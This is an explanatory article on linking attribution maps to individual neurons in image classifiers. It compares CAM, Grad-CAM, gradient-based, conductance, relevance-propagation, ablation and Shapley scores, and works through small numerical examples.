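# Linking attributions to individual neurons in vision models

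## What attribution maps and neuron activation maps each show

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixels as input and scores every class in a fixed list, such as "Labrador retriever" or "soup bowl". Two kinds of picture help people see how the pixels led to the scores. An attribution map (called a "saliency map" or "heatmap" in many papers) colours each part of the image by how much it contributed to the score for one chosen class, but it doesn't show which neurons, the network's internal units, were involved. An activation map shows where in the image one neuron responded, but not whether that response affected the score. Methods that link attributions to neurons try to show both which neurons contributed to the score and where in the image they responded.

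### From pixels to class scores

For most of the 2010s, the standard image classifier was the convolutional network. Each layer runs a set of learned filters at every position in the output of the layer below, so a filter that responds to a floppy ear does so wherever the ear appears in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on visual tools for looking inside such networks, describes a layer's output as a cube of numbers, called activations. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, meaning the filter that produced the number. Early layers respond to edges, and later layers respond to more complex shapes and parts of objects.

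The top of the network turns the last cube into one score per class, called a logit, which has no fixed upper or lower limit. The softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one. A class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fell, so explanations usually target the logit instead.

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed that an image classifier does not need convolutions. Their vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, or token. It also adds a class token, which does not correspond to any patch. In every layer, self-attention moves information between tokens from any part of the image, and then a two-layer network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, processes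 each token separately. The model computes the logits from the final state of the class token alone.

### Neurons and activation maps

Papers use the word "neuron" loosely. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that it has covered hidden units, whole hidden layers and individual latent variables. In a convolutional network, it can mean one filter at one position. But the filter has the same weights at every position, so it is natural to describe the whole channel. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) accordingly attaches its explanations to channels, and in this sense a neuron of a convolutional network is one channel.

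In a vision transformer the counterpart sits inside the MLP block. The block takes the current vector h of a token and computes

m = φ(W h + b),

where W and b are learned and φ is a nonlinear function (GELU, in the original design). Each entry of m is one neuron. That is the definition of Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, and Wang and colleagues pick the same place, the output of the block's first linear layer. The base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers with 3,072 such entries each, which makes 36,864 neurons. The vision models that Dravid and colleagues studied run from about 40,000 neurons to about 600,000. Not everyone follows this definition: in *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) a neuron is one coordinate of one patch's embedding, the vector that passes from layer to layer, so its findings about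 "neurons" concern different numbers.

An activation map is the grid of values that one neuron takes across the positions of one image. In a convolutional network, it is one channel of a layer's output. This map is usually coarser than the image, so *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) enlarges it to image size by interpolation before comparing it with the image's contents. For a vision transformer, Dravid and colleagues arrange the neuron's values at the patch tokens in the patches' original grid. They drop the class token and any register tokens (extra tokens that some models include) because these don't correspond to positions in the image.

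A transformer's activation map needs more careful reading than a convolutional network's, because self-attention lacks the locality that convolution builds into every layer and can bring information to a patch from anywhere in the image. A high value at one patch therefore need not mean that the cause lies in that patch. In *Vision Transformer Visualization*, coordinates at a background patch carried some information about a dog elsewhere in the image, though less than coordinates at patches on the dog. The map also leaves out the class token, from which the model produces its answer.

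In either architecture, a neuron's activation map does not depend on which class is being explained. It shows how the neuron responds to the image, but not how later layers use that response.

### Attribution maps

An attribution is a score for how much an input or internal unit contributed to a chosen output. An attribution map shows these scores laid out over the image. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* sorts the methods into two families. Perturbation methods alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. Gradient methods compute how fast the output would change with each pixel, and the simplest of them plots that rate. Some methods also compare the image with a baseline, such as a plain grey picture, and divide the difference between the two outputs among the pixels. Their maps depend a good deal on the choice of baseline.

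Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM build their attribution maps from activation maps, so the relationship between the two kinds of map is easiest to see in these methods.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping for convolutional networks with a particular ending. A pooling step reduces each activation map of the last convolutional layer to a single number, and the class score is a weighted sum of these numbers. Write fₖ(x, y) for the activation of neuron k at position (x, y), wₖ for the weight from that neuron to the class, and Z for the number of positions. With average pooling, the score is

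S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σₓ,ᵧ fₖ(x, y).

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so one can add up the neurons first, position by position:

M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y), and S = (1/Z) Σₓ,ᵧ M(x, y).

M is the class activation map, or class map for short. It is a weighted sum of activation maps, and its average is exactly the class score, leaving aside a constant bias term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. (They write the pooling as a plain sum. Later presentations, such as *CAM Back Again* (2024), take the average, and then the factor 1/Z appears.)

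A network small enough to work by hand makes this concrete. It has three neurons, A, B and C, on four positions, followed by average pooling and a single class score with no bias. On one image the neurons take these values:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Class weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
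| Class map | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | |

The class map's value at position 1 is 1 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 2. The map's four values add up to 6, and their average, 1.5, is the class score.

Such maps located objects well in real photographs. In one ImageNet benchmark, a system must name the object and draw a box around it, with five guesses allowed. Zhou and colleagues reached an error of 37.1% with a network trained only on class labels, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an earlier network trained with boxes. The maps also differ by class, as an attribution map should. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part.

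The price was the special ending. Zhou and colleagues had to cut the fully connected layers out of existing networks and train them again, which in most cases cost one or two percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by replacing the class weights with gradients. For each neuron they take the rate at which the class score would rise if one cell of its activation map rose, and average this over the positions:

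αₖ = (1/Z) Σₓ,ᵧ ∂S/∂fₖ(x, y).

The Grad-CAM map is then ReLU(Σₖ αₖ fₖ(x, y)), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the three-neuron network, raising any one cell of A by 1 raises the score by 0.25, so A gets the weight 0.25. B gets −0.125 and C gets 0.25. The map is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which is the class map divided by four. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that the two methods agree for every network with the special ending, up to a constant factor that rescaling the map for display removes. In other networks, the gradient describes only small changes around the given image, and the map is no longer exactly related to the score.

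Grad-CAM maps have two limits as explanations of a network's decision. They are coarse, with a grid of only 14 by 14 for VGG-16, a convolutional network that many of these experiments use. The ReLU also removes every location where the evidence, on balance, went against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because such locations probably belong to other objects, and because the maps located objects less well without it. Those are sound reasons when the aim is to find the object, but the removed locations are part of the explanation when the aim is to explain the decision.

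### The gap between where and what

Achtibat and colleagues give an example of what an attribution map can fail to show. A model classified a photograph as a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, and the map highlighted the bird's head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe. The map cannot show whether the stripe's color, its shape, or both influenced the classification, and it leaves unclear how much the head mattered compared with the feathers. The maps almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species, so they did little to explain why the model chose one species over another.

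In another example from Achtibat and colleagues, a model estimates people's ages, and the attribution falls on the eye region for three different faces. When they looked at the neurons involved, they found different features: large irises and round eyes for the age group 3 to 7, and heavy wrinkles around the eyes for the group over 60.

*Saliency Maps* describes a case where it is unclear even which parts of the image the network relied on. VGG-16 correctly classified a photograph of ramen as a soup bowl. A method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network may have relied on eggs together with chopsticks, or on the shape of the bowl plus some ingredients, but there is no ground truth to check either interpretation against.

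Sometimes, though, a location is enough to act on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM showed that it relied on the face and hairstyle. They suspected a gender stereotype and found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training images, accuracy rose to 90%. The map greatly narrowed the search, but people had to think of gender as the explanation and confirm it by counting the images and retraining the network.

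The gap arises because the formula for the class map sums over all the neurons at each position, and the individual terms cannot be recovered from the sum. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes the same point about saliency maps in general, which aggregate over channels and so cannot show which detectors at a position contributed most to the output.

Neuron activation maps can help show what each neuron detects. Bau and colleagues label neurons by comparing their activation maps with objects, parts, textures and colours that people have marked in a large set of images. One of their examples is a neuron in a scene classifier that detects table lamps. Such a label describes the neuron's behaviour over many images, and describes it badly if the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The label does not show whether the table-lamp neuron contributed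 to the network's classification of a particular living-room image.

The neuron's activation map for that living room would not be enough to tell either, because a neuron can respond strongly and still count against the class. Achtibat and colleagues found four neurons in a VGG-16 network that all respond to buttons and keys and have partly similar activation maps on the same image. For the class "remote control", the two neurons that respond to round buttons counted in favour, and one that responds to keyboard layouts counted against. For "laptop computer", the pattern was almost the reverse.

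Neurons A and B in the small network are a simple example of this case. Their activation maps are identical, and they differ only in their class weights, +1 and −0.5. The class map has the value 2 at positions 1, 3 and 4, although A and B are active at position 1 and C is active at positions 3 and 4. A network with a single neuron, an activation map of (2, 0, 2, 2) and a weight of 1 would produce the same class map and the same score of 1.5. Finding which neurons contributed to the score requires scoring each neuron separately from its own term in the sum.

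## How much one neuron contributes to a decision

In the three-neuron network, a neuron's contribution to the class score is its class weight times its average activation. All three neurons have an average activation of 1, so A contributes +1, B contributes −0.5 and C contributes +1, which gives a class score of 1.5. Removing a neuron subtracts its contribution, so removing B raises the score to 2 and removing A lowers it to 0.5.

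The arithmetic is this easy because only a weighted sum lies between those neurons and the class score. Most neurons in a real network have several nonlinear layers above them, so one neuron's effect depends on how active the others are. Researchers have proposed many contribution scores for these neurons. The scores match on the small network but can differ widely on other networks, mostly because they measure different things.

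### Activation times gradient

The cheapest score multiplies each activation by the gradient of the class score and adds up the results over the positions:

cₖ = Σₓ,ᵧ fₖ(x, y) · ∂S/∂fₖ(x, y).

For A, this gives 4 × 0.25 = 1. The score estimates how far the class score would fall if the neuron's activation went to zero, assuming the slope at the current image stays constant. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* ranks channels this way and calls the method "channel attribution". The article uses the formula because it is simple, and says there is reason to doubt all existing attribution methods.

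Attribution patching is the same idea with a different reference point. It comes from research on language models, where activation patching replaces an activation with its value on another input and runs the model again to see what changes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaced the extra runs with a gradient. For a neuron with activation hₖ and a replacement value h̄ₖ, such as its average over a dataset, the estimated contribution is

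cₖ = (hₖ − h̄ₖ) · ∂S/∂hₖ.

A gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Suppose a neuron with activation a = 2 feeds an output y = min(1, a), which stops rising once a reaches 1. The slope at a = 2 is zero, so the neuron's gradient score is zero, yet removing the neuron takes y from 1 to 0. This effect, called saturation, causes false negatives, where neurons that matter get low scores. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of failure in attribution patching on language models, both of which produce a significant number of false negatives.

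### Internal influence

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, leave out the activation and average the gradient over a set of images. They split the network at a layer into a lower part h, which turns an image x into activations z, and an upper part g, which turns the activations into the output to explain. The influence of neuron k is

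χₖ = ∫ ∂g/∂zₖ · P(x) dx,

with the gradient taken at z = h(x). P is a distribution over images, which the user chooses. If it contains only one image, the influence is the plain gradient there. If it covers all images of a class, the influence describes the class as a whole.

Influence measures how fast the output would change if the neuron's activation changed. In the three-neuron network, the influences of the average activations are +1, −0.5 and +1. These match the contributions only because each average activation is 1. If A's average activation were doubled, its contribution would double but its influence would stay at +1.

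Researchers can also choose which output to explain. Leino and colleagues looked for the channel in VGG-16 with the most influence on the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score. In most of their images, the visualization of that channel highlighted the top of the car, where the two classes differ.

Leino and colleagues also tested whether influence finds better neurons than activation does. From the 4,096 neurons of VGG-16's first fully connected layer, they kept only those with the strongest positive or negative influence on one class, and used the reduced network to decide whether an image belonged to that class. The full network recognised 14% of chainsaws, the network reduced by influence recognised 71%, and one reduced by average activation recognised 21%, all without false alarms. They searched for the number of neurons that worked best, which inflates the results for both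 reduced networks. Even so, the neurons chosen by influence were more useful than those chosen by activation.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients is a method for scoring pixels that gets around saturation. It starts from a baseline image x′, often a black one, and adds up the gradients on the way from there to the actual image x. The score of pixel i for an output F is

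IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, carried the method over to neurons. By the chain rule, each pixel's gradient splits into parts that pass through the different neurons of a layer. The conductance of a neuron with activation yₖ collects its part from all the pixels:

Condₖ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yₖ) · (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ) dα.

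For a whole channel, they add up the conductances at its positions.

The formula looks expensive, because it needs the gradient of every neuron with respect to every pixel. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that it doesn't. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which pixel i changes as α goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying it by ∂yₖ/∂xᵢ and summing over the pixels therefore gives the rate at which the neuron itself changes, and the formula becomes

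Condₖ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yₖ) · (dyₖ/dα) dα.

In practice, we fade the image in over a number of steps, multiply the change in the neuron's activation at each step by the current gradient, and add up the products. For y = min(1, a), the slope is 1 as a rises from 0 to 1 and 0 as a rises from 1 to 2, so the neuron correctly gets a score of 1.

The conductances of all neurons in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output on the image and on the baseline. This property is called completeness, and Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise internal influence for lacking it. In their example, a neuron passes its activation of −1 straight to the output. The neuron's conductance is −1, the same as the output, but its internal influence is +1.

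Leino and colleagues reply that measures of sensitivity need not add up to any particular total. Both numbers in the example are right, because raising the neuron's activation would raise the output, even though its present activation lowers the output. But a list of contributions to one decision is easier to use if it adds up to the whole score, so completeness is useful there.

Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that integrated gradients depends on how the network responds to half-faded images. These are unlike anything in its training data, and its response to them may have little to do with how it responds to real photographs.

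### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method that starts from the class score and divides it among the neurons, layer by layer, down to the pixels. Let aᵢ be the activation of a neuron, wᵢⱼ its weight to neuron j in the next layer, and zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ what it sends there. Neuron j receives the total zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ. If j has relevance Rⱼ, it passes that relevance down in proportion to what it received:

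Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

The shares of each neuron's inputs add up to one, so the relevances in every layer add up to the class score. This conservation property holds exactly only if there are no bias terms or the biases get no share. Achtibat and colleagues score a channel by adding up its relevance over all positions, which gives +1, −0.5 and +1 in the three-neuron network.

In a network of ReLU neurons, this basic rule makes a neuron's relevance equal to its activation times its gradient, provided that the biases keep their share of the relevance. An active ReLU neuron has aⱼ = zⱼ, so dividing the rule by aᵢ gives Rᵢ/aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (Rⱼ/aⱼ), which is the same recursion that backpropagation uses to compute gradients.

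The basic rule also produces very large shares when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. If a neuron receives +1 from one input and −0.99 from another, zⱼ is only 0.01, and the two inputs get 100 times and −99 times its relevance. Practitioners therefore change the rule. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of classifiers for tissue images, adds a constant ε with the sign of zⱼ to the denominator in the final layer and uses another variant in the convolutional layers. With ε = 1, the shares in the example shrink to about 0.99 and −0.98. These add up to about 0.01, so nearly all of the neuron's relevance is lost before it reaches the inputs. A neuron's score thus depends partly on which rule the user picks for each layer.

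### Ablation

The most direct way to find out what a neuron adds is to take it away. One replaces its activation with a fixed value, runs the rest of the network again and records the drop in the class score:

cₖ = S(x) − S(x with neuron k ablated).

For B this is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The result is exact, and saturation such as that in y = min(1, a) does not distort it. The same operation is used later to test explanations built from other scores.

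A neuron's measured contribution depends on which output is recorded. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends the difference between the logits of two answers. Most effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. Taking the difference also cancels any equal increase a neuron makes to every class's logit. Such an increase leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't help any class. Shrikumar and colleagues remove it by subtracting a neuron's average contribution over all the classes from its contribution to each.

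### Shapley values

Ablation tests a neuron with all the others in place. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, wanted a score that also covers its interactions with other neurons, and took one from game theory, where Shapley values divide the winnings of a team among its members. For a network of n neurons, let V(T) be its performance when only the neurons in the set T are intact. The value of neuron k is

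φₖ = (1/n) · Σ_T [V(T ∪ {k}) − V(T)] / C(n − 1, |T|),

where the sum runs over all sets T that leave out k, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of such sets with the same size as T. Put more simply, one starts with every neuron ablated and restores them one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is the average change in performance at the moment when k comes back.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the full performance among neurons that has three properties. A neuron that never changes the performance gets zero, two interchangeable neurons get equal values, and if the performance measure V is a sum of two measures, each neuron's value is the sum of its values under those two measures. V can be the class score on one image, but Ghorbani and Zou mostly used accuracy over many images, so their values describe how much a neuron contributes to the network's performance in general.

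Some of those values were very large. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, has 17,216 filters (one per channel) below its final layer. Removing the ten with the highest values cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty at random did not change its accuracy.

Changing V changes which neurons score highest. Ghorbani and Zou ranked filters by how much they helped an attacker fool the network with tiny changes to the image, and this ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for accuracy.

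### Regression on random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, start from the prediction one would like to make: what happens to the output on this image if some set of components goes missing? Their method, COAR, ablates a random set, records the output, and repeats this many thousands of times. It then fits a linear regression,

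output ≈ b + Σ wₖ, summed over the components left intact,

and the weight wₖ is the contribution of component k. The output is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes.

The experiment on a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) with 22,720 filters used 100,000 random ablations, each of 5% of the filters. The experiment on a vision transformer used 200,000, and its components were 82,944 rows of weight matrices, a wider set than the MLP neurons. On new random ablations of the ResNet-50, the outputs predicted by adding up fixed effects had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs, although nothing guarantees that the sum can describe such a network.

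### When two neurons can replace each other

The scores can differ even with only two neurons. For example, if the output is y = min(1, a + b) and the activations a and b are both 1, setting either one to 0 leaves y at 1, and y falls to 0 only when both are set to 0.

| Score | What it measures | Result for a |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | The effect of a slight change in a, scaled up to the whole of a | 0 |
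| Influence at this image | How fast y changes with a | 0 |
| Ablation of one neuron | The effect of losing a alone | 0 |
| Conductance from zero | The part of y's rise that comes through a as both neurons grow together | 0.5 |
| Relevance propagation | The share of y's input that comes from a | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | The average effect of restoring a, over all orders | 0.5 |
| Regression, half the neurons ablated | The average effect of a when b is missing half the time | 0.5 |
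| Regression, 5% ablated | The average effect of a when b is missing 5% of the time | 0.05 |

Neuron b gets the same results by symmetry. The first two results are zero because the slope of y is zero at a + b = 2. The ablation result is zero because removing a leaves y unchanged at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1.

For conductance, both neurons rise from 0 to 1 together. The slope of y with respect to each neuron is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 afterwards, so each neuron gets 0.5. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the neurons can be restored. Restoring a first raises y from 0 to 1, and restoring it second changes nothing, so the average is 0.5. For the two regression results, each neuron is assumed to be removed at random, independently of the other. Neuron a then affects y only when b is missing, so its weight is the probability that b is missing.

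All of these numbers are valid. Someone who wants to know how much removing a changes y should get zero, and 0.5 would mislead them because y does not drop to 0.5. But someone who sees zeros for both a and b may wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the output.

Relevance propagation can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Its result of 0.5 treats the limit as a single neuron that receives a + b. The same function can be built from ReLU neurons as y = s − ReLU(s − 1), with s = a + b = 2. The direct path then gives s a relevance of 2. The ReLU neuron has relevance −1 and receives 2 from s and −1 from its bias, so the path through it gives s a relevance of (2/1) × (−1) = −2. The total for s is zero, and so are the relevances of a and b. Shrikumar and colleagues note the same weakness in DeepLIFT, a related method that compares activations with those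 on a reference input. Conductance gives 0.5 for both versions of this function.

Training affects how often neurons can replace each other. Ghorbani and Zou trained a small face classifier with dropout, which switches filters off at random so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. The filters' Shapley values were closer to zero than in a version trained without dropout, and removing the best filters reduced performance less, although removing the top thirty still ruined it.

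### The choice of baseline

A neuron's contribution is measured against a baseline activation that represents its absence, and zero is only one possible baseline. Suppose that B in the three-neuron network had an average activation of 1 on every image in the dataset. It would contribute −0.5 relative to zero but nothing relative to its own mean, because it lowers this image's score no more than any other's. The mean is a suitable baseline for finding what is special about an image, while zero is suitable for measuring the full effect of the detector's response.

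When a neuron's contribution is measured relative to its mean activation, the absence of evidence against a class counts as support for it. Suppose a neuron that counts against the class has a gradient of −0.5 and an average activation of 1, but an activation of 0 on the image in question. Its contribution is 0 relative to zero, but (0 − 1) × (−0.5) = +0.5 relative to its mean.

*Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) finds no consensus on what should replace an ablated component. Ghorbani and Zou use the filter's mean output, so that the next layer receives a signal of the usual average size. Shrikumar and colleagues use the neuron's activation on a reference image. Shah and colleagues set a filter's weights to zero, but warn that ablation pushes the rest of the network into an unusual state, so the contributions they estimate describe the effects of that push rather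 than of simply removing the filter. This warning applies especially to Shapley values, which average over networks with most of their neurons ablated.

### Signs and positions

The scores based on gradients, relevance or ablation can be negative, unlike a ReLU neuron's activation, and the most negative scores are sometimes the useful ones. Ghorbani and Zou studied a network that classified faces as male or female but was right on only 54.7% of Black women's faces. They scored its filters by their contribution to accuracy on a test set balanced by gender and skin colour, then removed the filters with the most negative scores. This raised accuracy on Black women's faces to 81.9% without retraining, with only a small loss of accuracy on the original data.

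A channel's scores can cancel out when they are added up over all positions. A channel in a middle layer may support the class at one place in the image and count against it at another, so the sum can be close to zero even though both effects are large. This cannot happen in the last layer of a network with average pooling, because a channel has the same class weight everywhere. Keeping every position of every channel separate would avoid this, but *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that it leaves tens of thousands of numbers. A compromise is to rank the channels by their sums and then draw a map for each of the top few.

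The gradients at single positions can also be unreliable. GoogLeNet, the network in that article, has max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small window and send the whole gradient back to that value. This produced checkerboard patterns in the scores by position. To counter this, the article divided the gradient within each window in proportion to activation. The resulting pictures are cleaner, but they no longer show the network's true gradient.

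### Cost and agreement on real networks

Activation times gradient needs one forward and one backward pass to score every neuron in the network, and relevance propagation takes about as much computation. Conductance needs that pair of passes for each step of the fade. On a network for handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues measured 564 seconds for conductance with ten steps and 14 seconds for the gradient times the difference from the reference. Their program processed the images one by one, so faster versions are possible.

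Ablation takes one forward pass per neuron, or 36,864 passes per image for the base vision transformer. Kramár and colleagues suggest using attribution patching to narrow down the candidates, then exact patching to check them.

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute because the number of sets doubles with every neuron. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of neurons and skip the steps at which too few neurons are intact for the network to work. They also stop sampling a neuron once it is clearly inside or outside the top hundred. On their face classifier, stopping early cut the number of samples for most filters from about 100,000 to under 10,000. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026), which applies the values to networks that learn one task after another, still uses the same kind of sampling.

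Scores that take little compute can do well at predicting the effect of removing a single neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 ImageNet images, ablated the ten filters that each method ranked highest, one at a time, and compared the drops in the class score with the method's scores. The correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation alone. They note that this test favours activation times gradient, since removing one filter is much like taking a small step along the gradient.

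They preferred a different test, in which a new classifier had to tell five classes apart using only the filters each method selected. With five filters, conductance reached 69% accuracy, activation times gradient 57%, influence 49% and activation 47%. With twenty filters, conductance led activation times gradient by only four points, 88% to 84%.

Conductance works less well when many neurons are removed at once. To reduce Inception-v3 to chance accuracy, Ghorbani and Zou had to remove about twice as many filters when they chose them by conductance as when they chose them by Shapley value. In Shah and colleagues' random ablations, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of single ablations. Conductance and internal influence did even worse.

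Each score tends to do best on the test that most resembles its own definition. COAR, for example, was fitted to the effects of random ablations and then tested on more random ablations. The published comparisons therefore don't settle which score is best, but they do help with choosing one. Ablation gives the exact effect of removing a single neuron on a single image, and activation times gradient is a good substitute that takes less compute. For predicting the effect of removing many neurons together, a method fitted to such removals is worth the extra compute. Raw activation is a poor choice for either purpose.

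### Fifty neurons per class in a vision transformer

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, used attribution patching to ask whether pruning, which sets most of a network's weights to zero, makes a vision transformer easier to interpret. The main model was DeiT-III, which is the same size as the base vision transformer. For every ImageNet class, Zhang picked the 50 neurons in the last block with the largest values of

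|(hₖ − h̄ₖ) · ∂S/∂hₖ|,

where h̄ₖ is the neuron's mean activation. Scoring all the neurons for all 1,000 classes by exact ablation would have taken far longer.

In this block, a neuron contributes only through the class token, because no later self-attention can carry information from the image patches to that token. The contribution is therefore not tied to a location in the image, and finding where it came from requires tracing it back through the earlier layers.

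Zhang then used the AUROC to measure how well each chosen neuron separates its class from the others. The AUROC is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random image of its class than on a random image of another class, so 0.5 is chance. In the original model, the chosen neurons averaged 0.351, so many of them were less active on their own class than on other classes.

Activation in these neurons counts against the class. The formula compares each activation with its mean, so their inactivity on images of the class helps raise the score. Taking the absolute value would have included them anyway. Zhang's measure of discriminability includes both kinds of neuron because it uses the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC.

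By that measure, the original model's neurons scored 0.853. After Zhang removed 70% of the weights and trained the rest further to recover accuracy, the score was 0.791. A copy that got the same extra training without any pruning scored 0.773. The extra training therefore made the neurons less specific to their classes, and pruning, if anything, offset a little of that loss. Each model has its own fifty neurons per class, so part of the change may come from different neurons entering the list.

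Pruning did not have the same small benefit in DeiT-B, an older model of the same size. It made the neurons worse, and further training again made them less discriminative.

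## Where in the image a given neuron mattered

Neuron A in the three-neuron network contributes +1 to the class score, but we cannot tell from this number which part of the image the contribution came from. We can find the location with a small change to layer-wise relevance propagation. We stop at the neuron's layer, keep only that neuron's relevance, and propagate it back to the pixels. This produces a neuron-conditional map, an attribution map restricted to the part of the decision that passes through that neuron.

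Achtibat and colleagues introduced this method as concept relevance propagation. The name reflects their working assumption that each neuron stands for a concept people can recognise, but the calculation does not require this to be true.

### Concept relevance propagation

The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and store every activation.
2. Choose a class. Its score becomes the starting relevance, and every other class starts at zero.
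3. Send the relevance back, layer by layer, to the layer that contains the chosen neuron.
4. In that layer, set the relevance of all other neurons to zero. A chosen channel keeps its relevance at every position.
5. Send what is left on to the pixels.

Choosing a neuron in step 4 is the same operation as choosing a class in step 2. Both multiply relevances by zero or one during an ordinary backward pass, so a map for one neuron takes about as long to compute as a map for the whole decision.

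In the layer with the mask, the relevance that neuron j sends to neuron i below it becomes

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · δⱼₖ · Rⱼ,

where k is the chosen neuron and δⱼₖ is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Without δⱼₖ, this is the ordinary propagation rule. If we make a map for every neuron in the layer and add the maps up, each j is the chosen neuron exactly once, so δⱼₖ drops out:

Σₖ Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · δⱼₖ · Rⱼ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ = Rᵢ.

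In lower layers, the shares zᵢⱼ / zⱼ depend on activations and weights, but not on how much relevance arrives. Relevance is therefore split in the same proportions for every map, so the maps still add up to the ordinary attribution map at the pixels.

In the three-neuron network, the relevance of a cell is its activation times the class weight, divided by the four positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Total |
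|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ordinary map | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The totals are the neurons' contributions. The separate maps also show that position 1 is the only one where two neurons disagree.

The maps add up in this way even if the propagation rule loses relevance, although the ordinary map then no longer adds up to the class score. But if a skip connection carries a layer's input past the layer unchanged, the maps for neurons inside the bypassed part add up to less than the whole decision, because they include only the relevance that went through that part.

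A neuron's total contribution can also differ from what its map suggests. For a photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues found that fur contributed more than the eye, but the eye stood out on the ordinary map because its smaller total was concentrated in far fewer pixels.

### Where a neuron fired and where it counted

A neuron can have three different maps for the same image. Its activation map shows where it fired. A second map shows which pixels made it fire, using a backward pass that starts from the neuron's own activations instead of the class score. The third, the neuron-conditional map, starts from the class score and shows which pixels affected that score through the neuron.

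Suppose position 1 in the small network covers two pixels, p with value 3 and q with value 1. Neuron A computes p + q and neuron B computes 4q, so both have an activation of 4.

| | Activation at position 1 | What made it fire | Neuron-conditional map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | p: 3, q: 1 | p: +0.75, q: +0.25 |
| B | 4 | p: 0, q: 4 | p: 0, q: −0.5 |

The ordinary map assigns +0.75 to p and −0.25 to q, but it does not show that q supports the class through A and counts against it through B.

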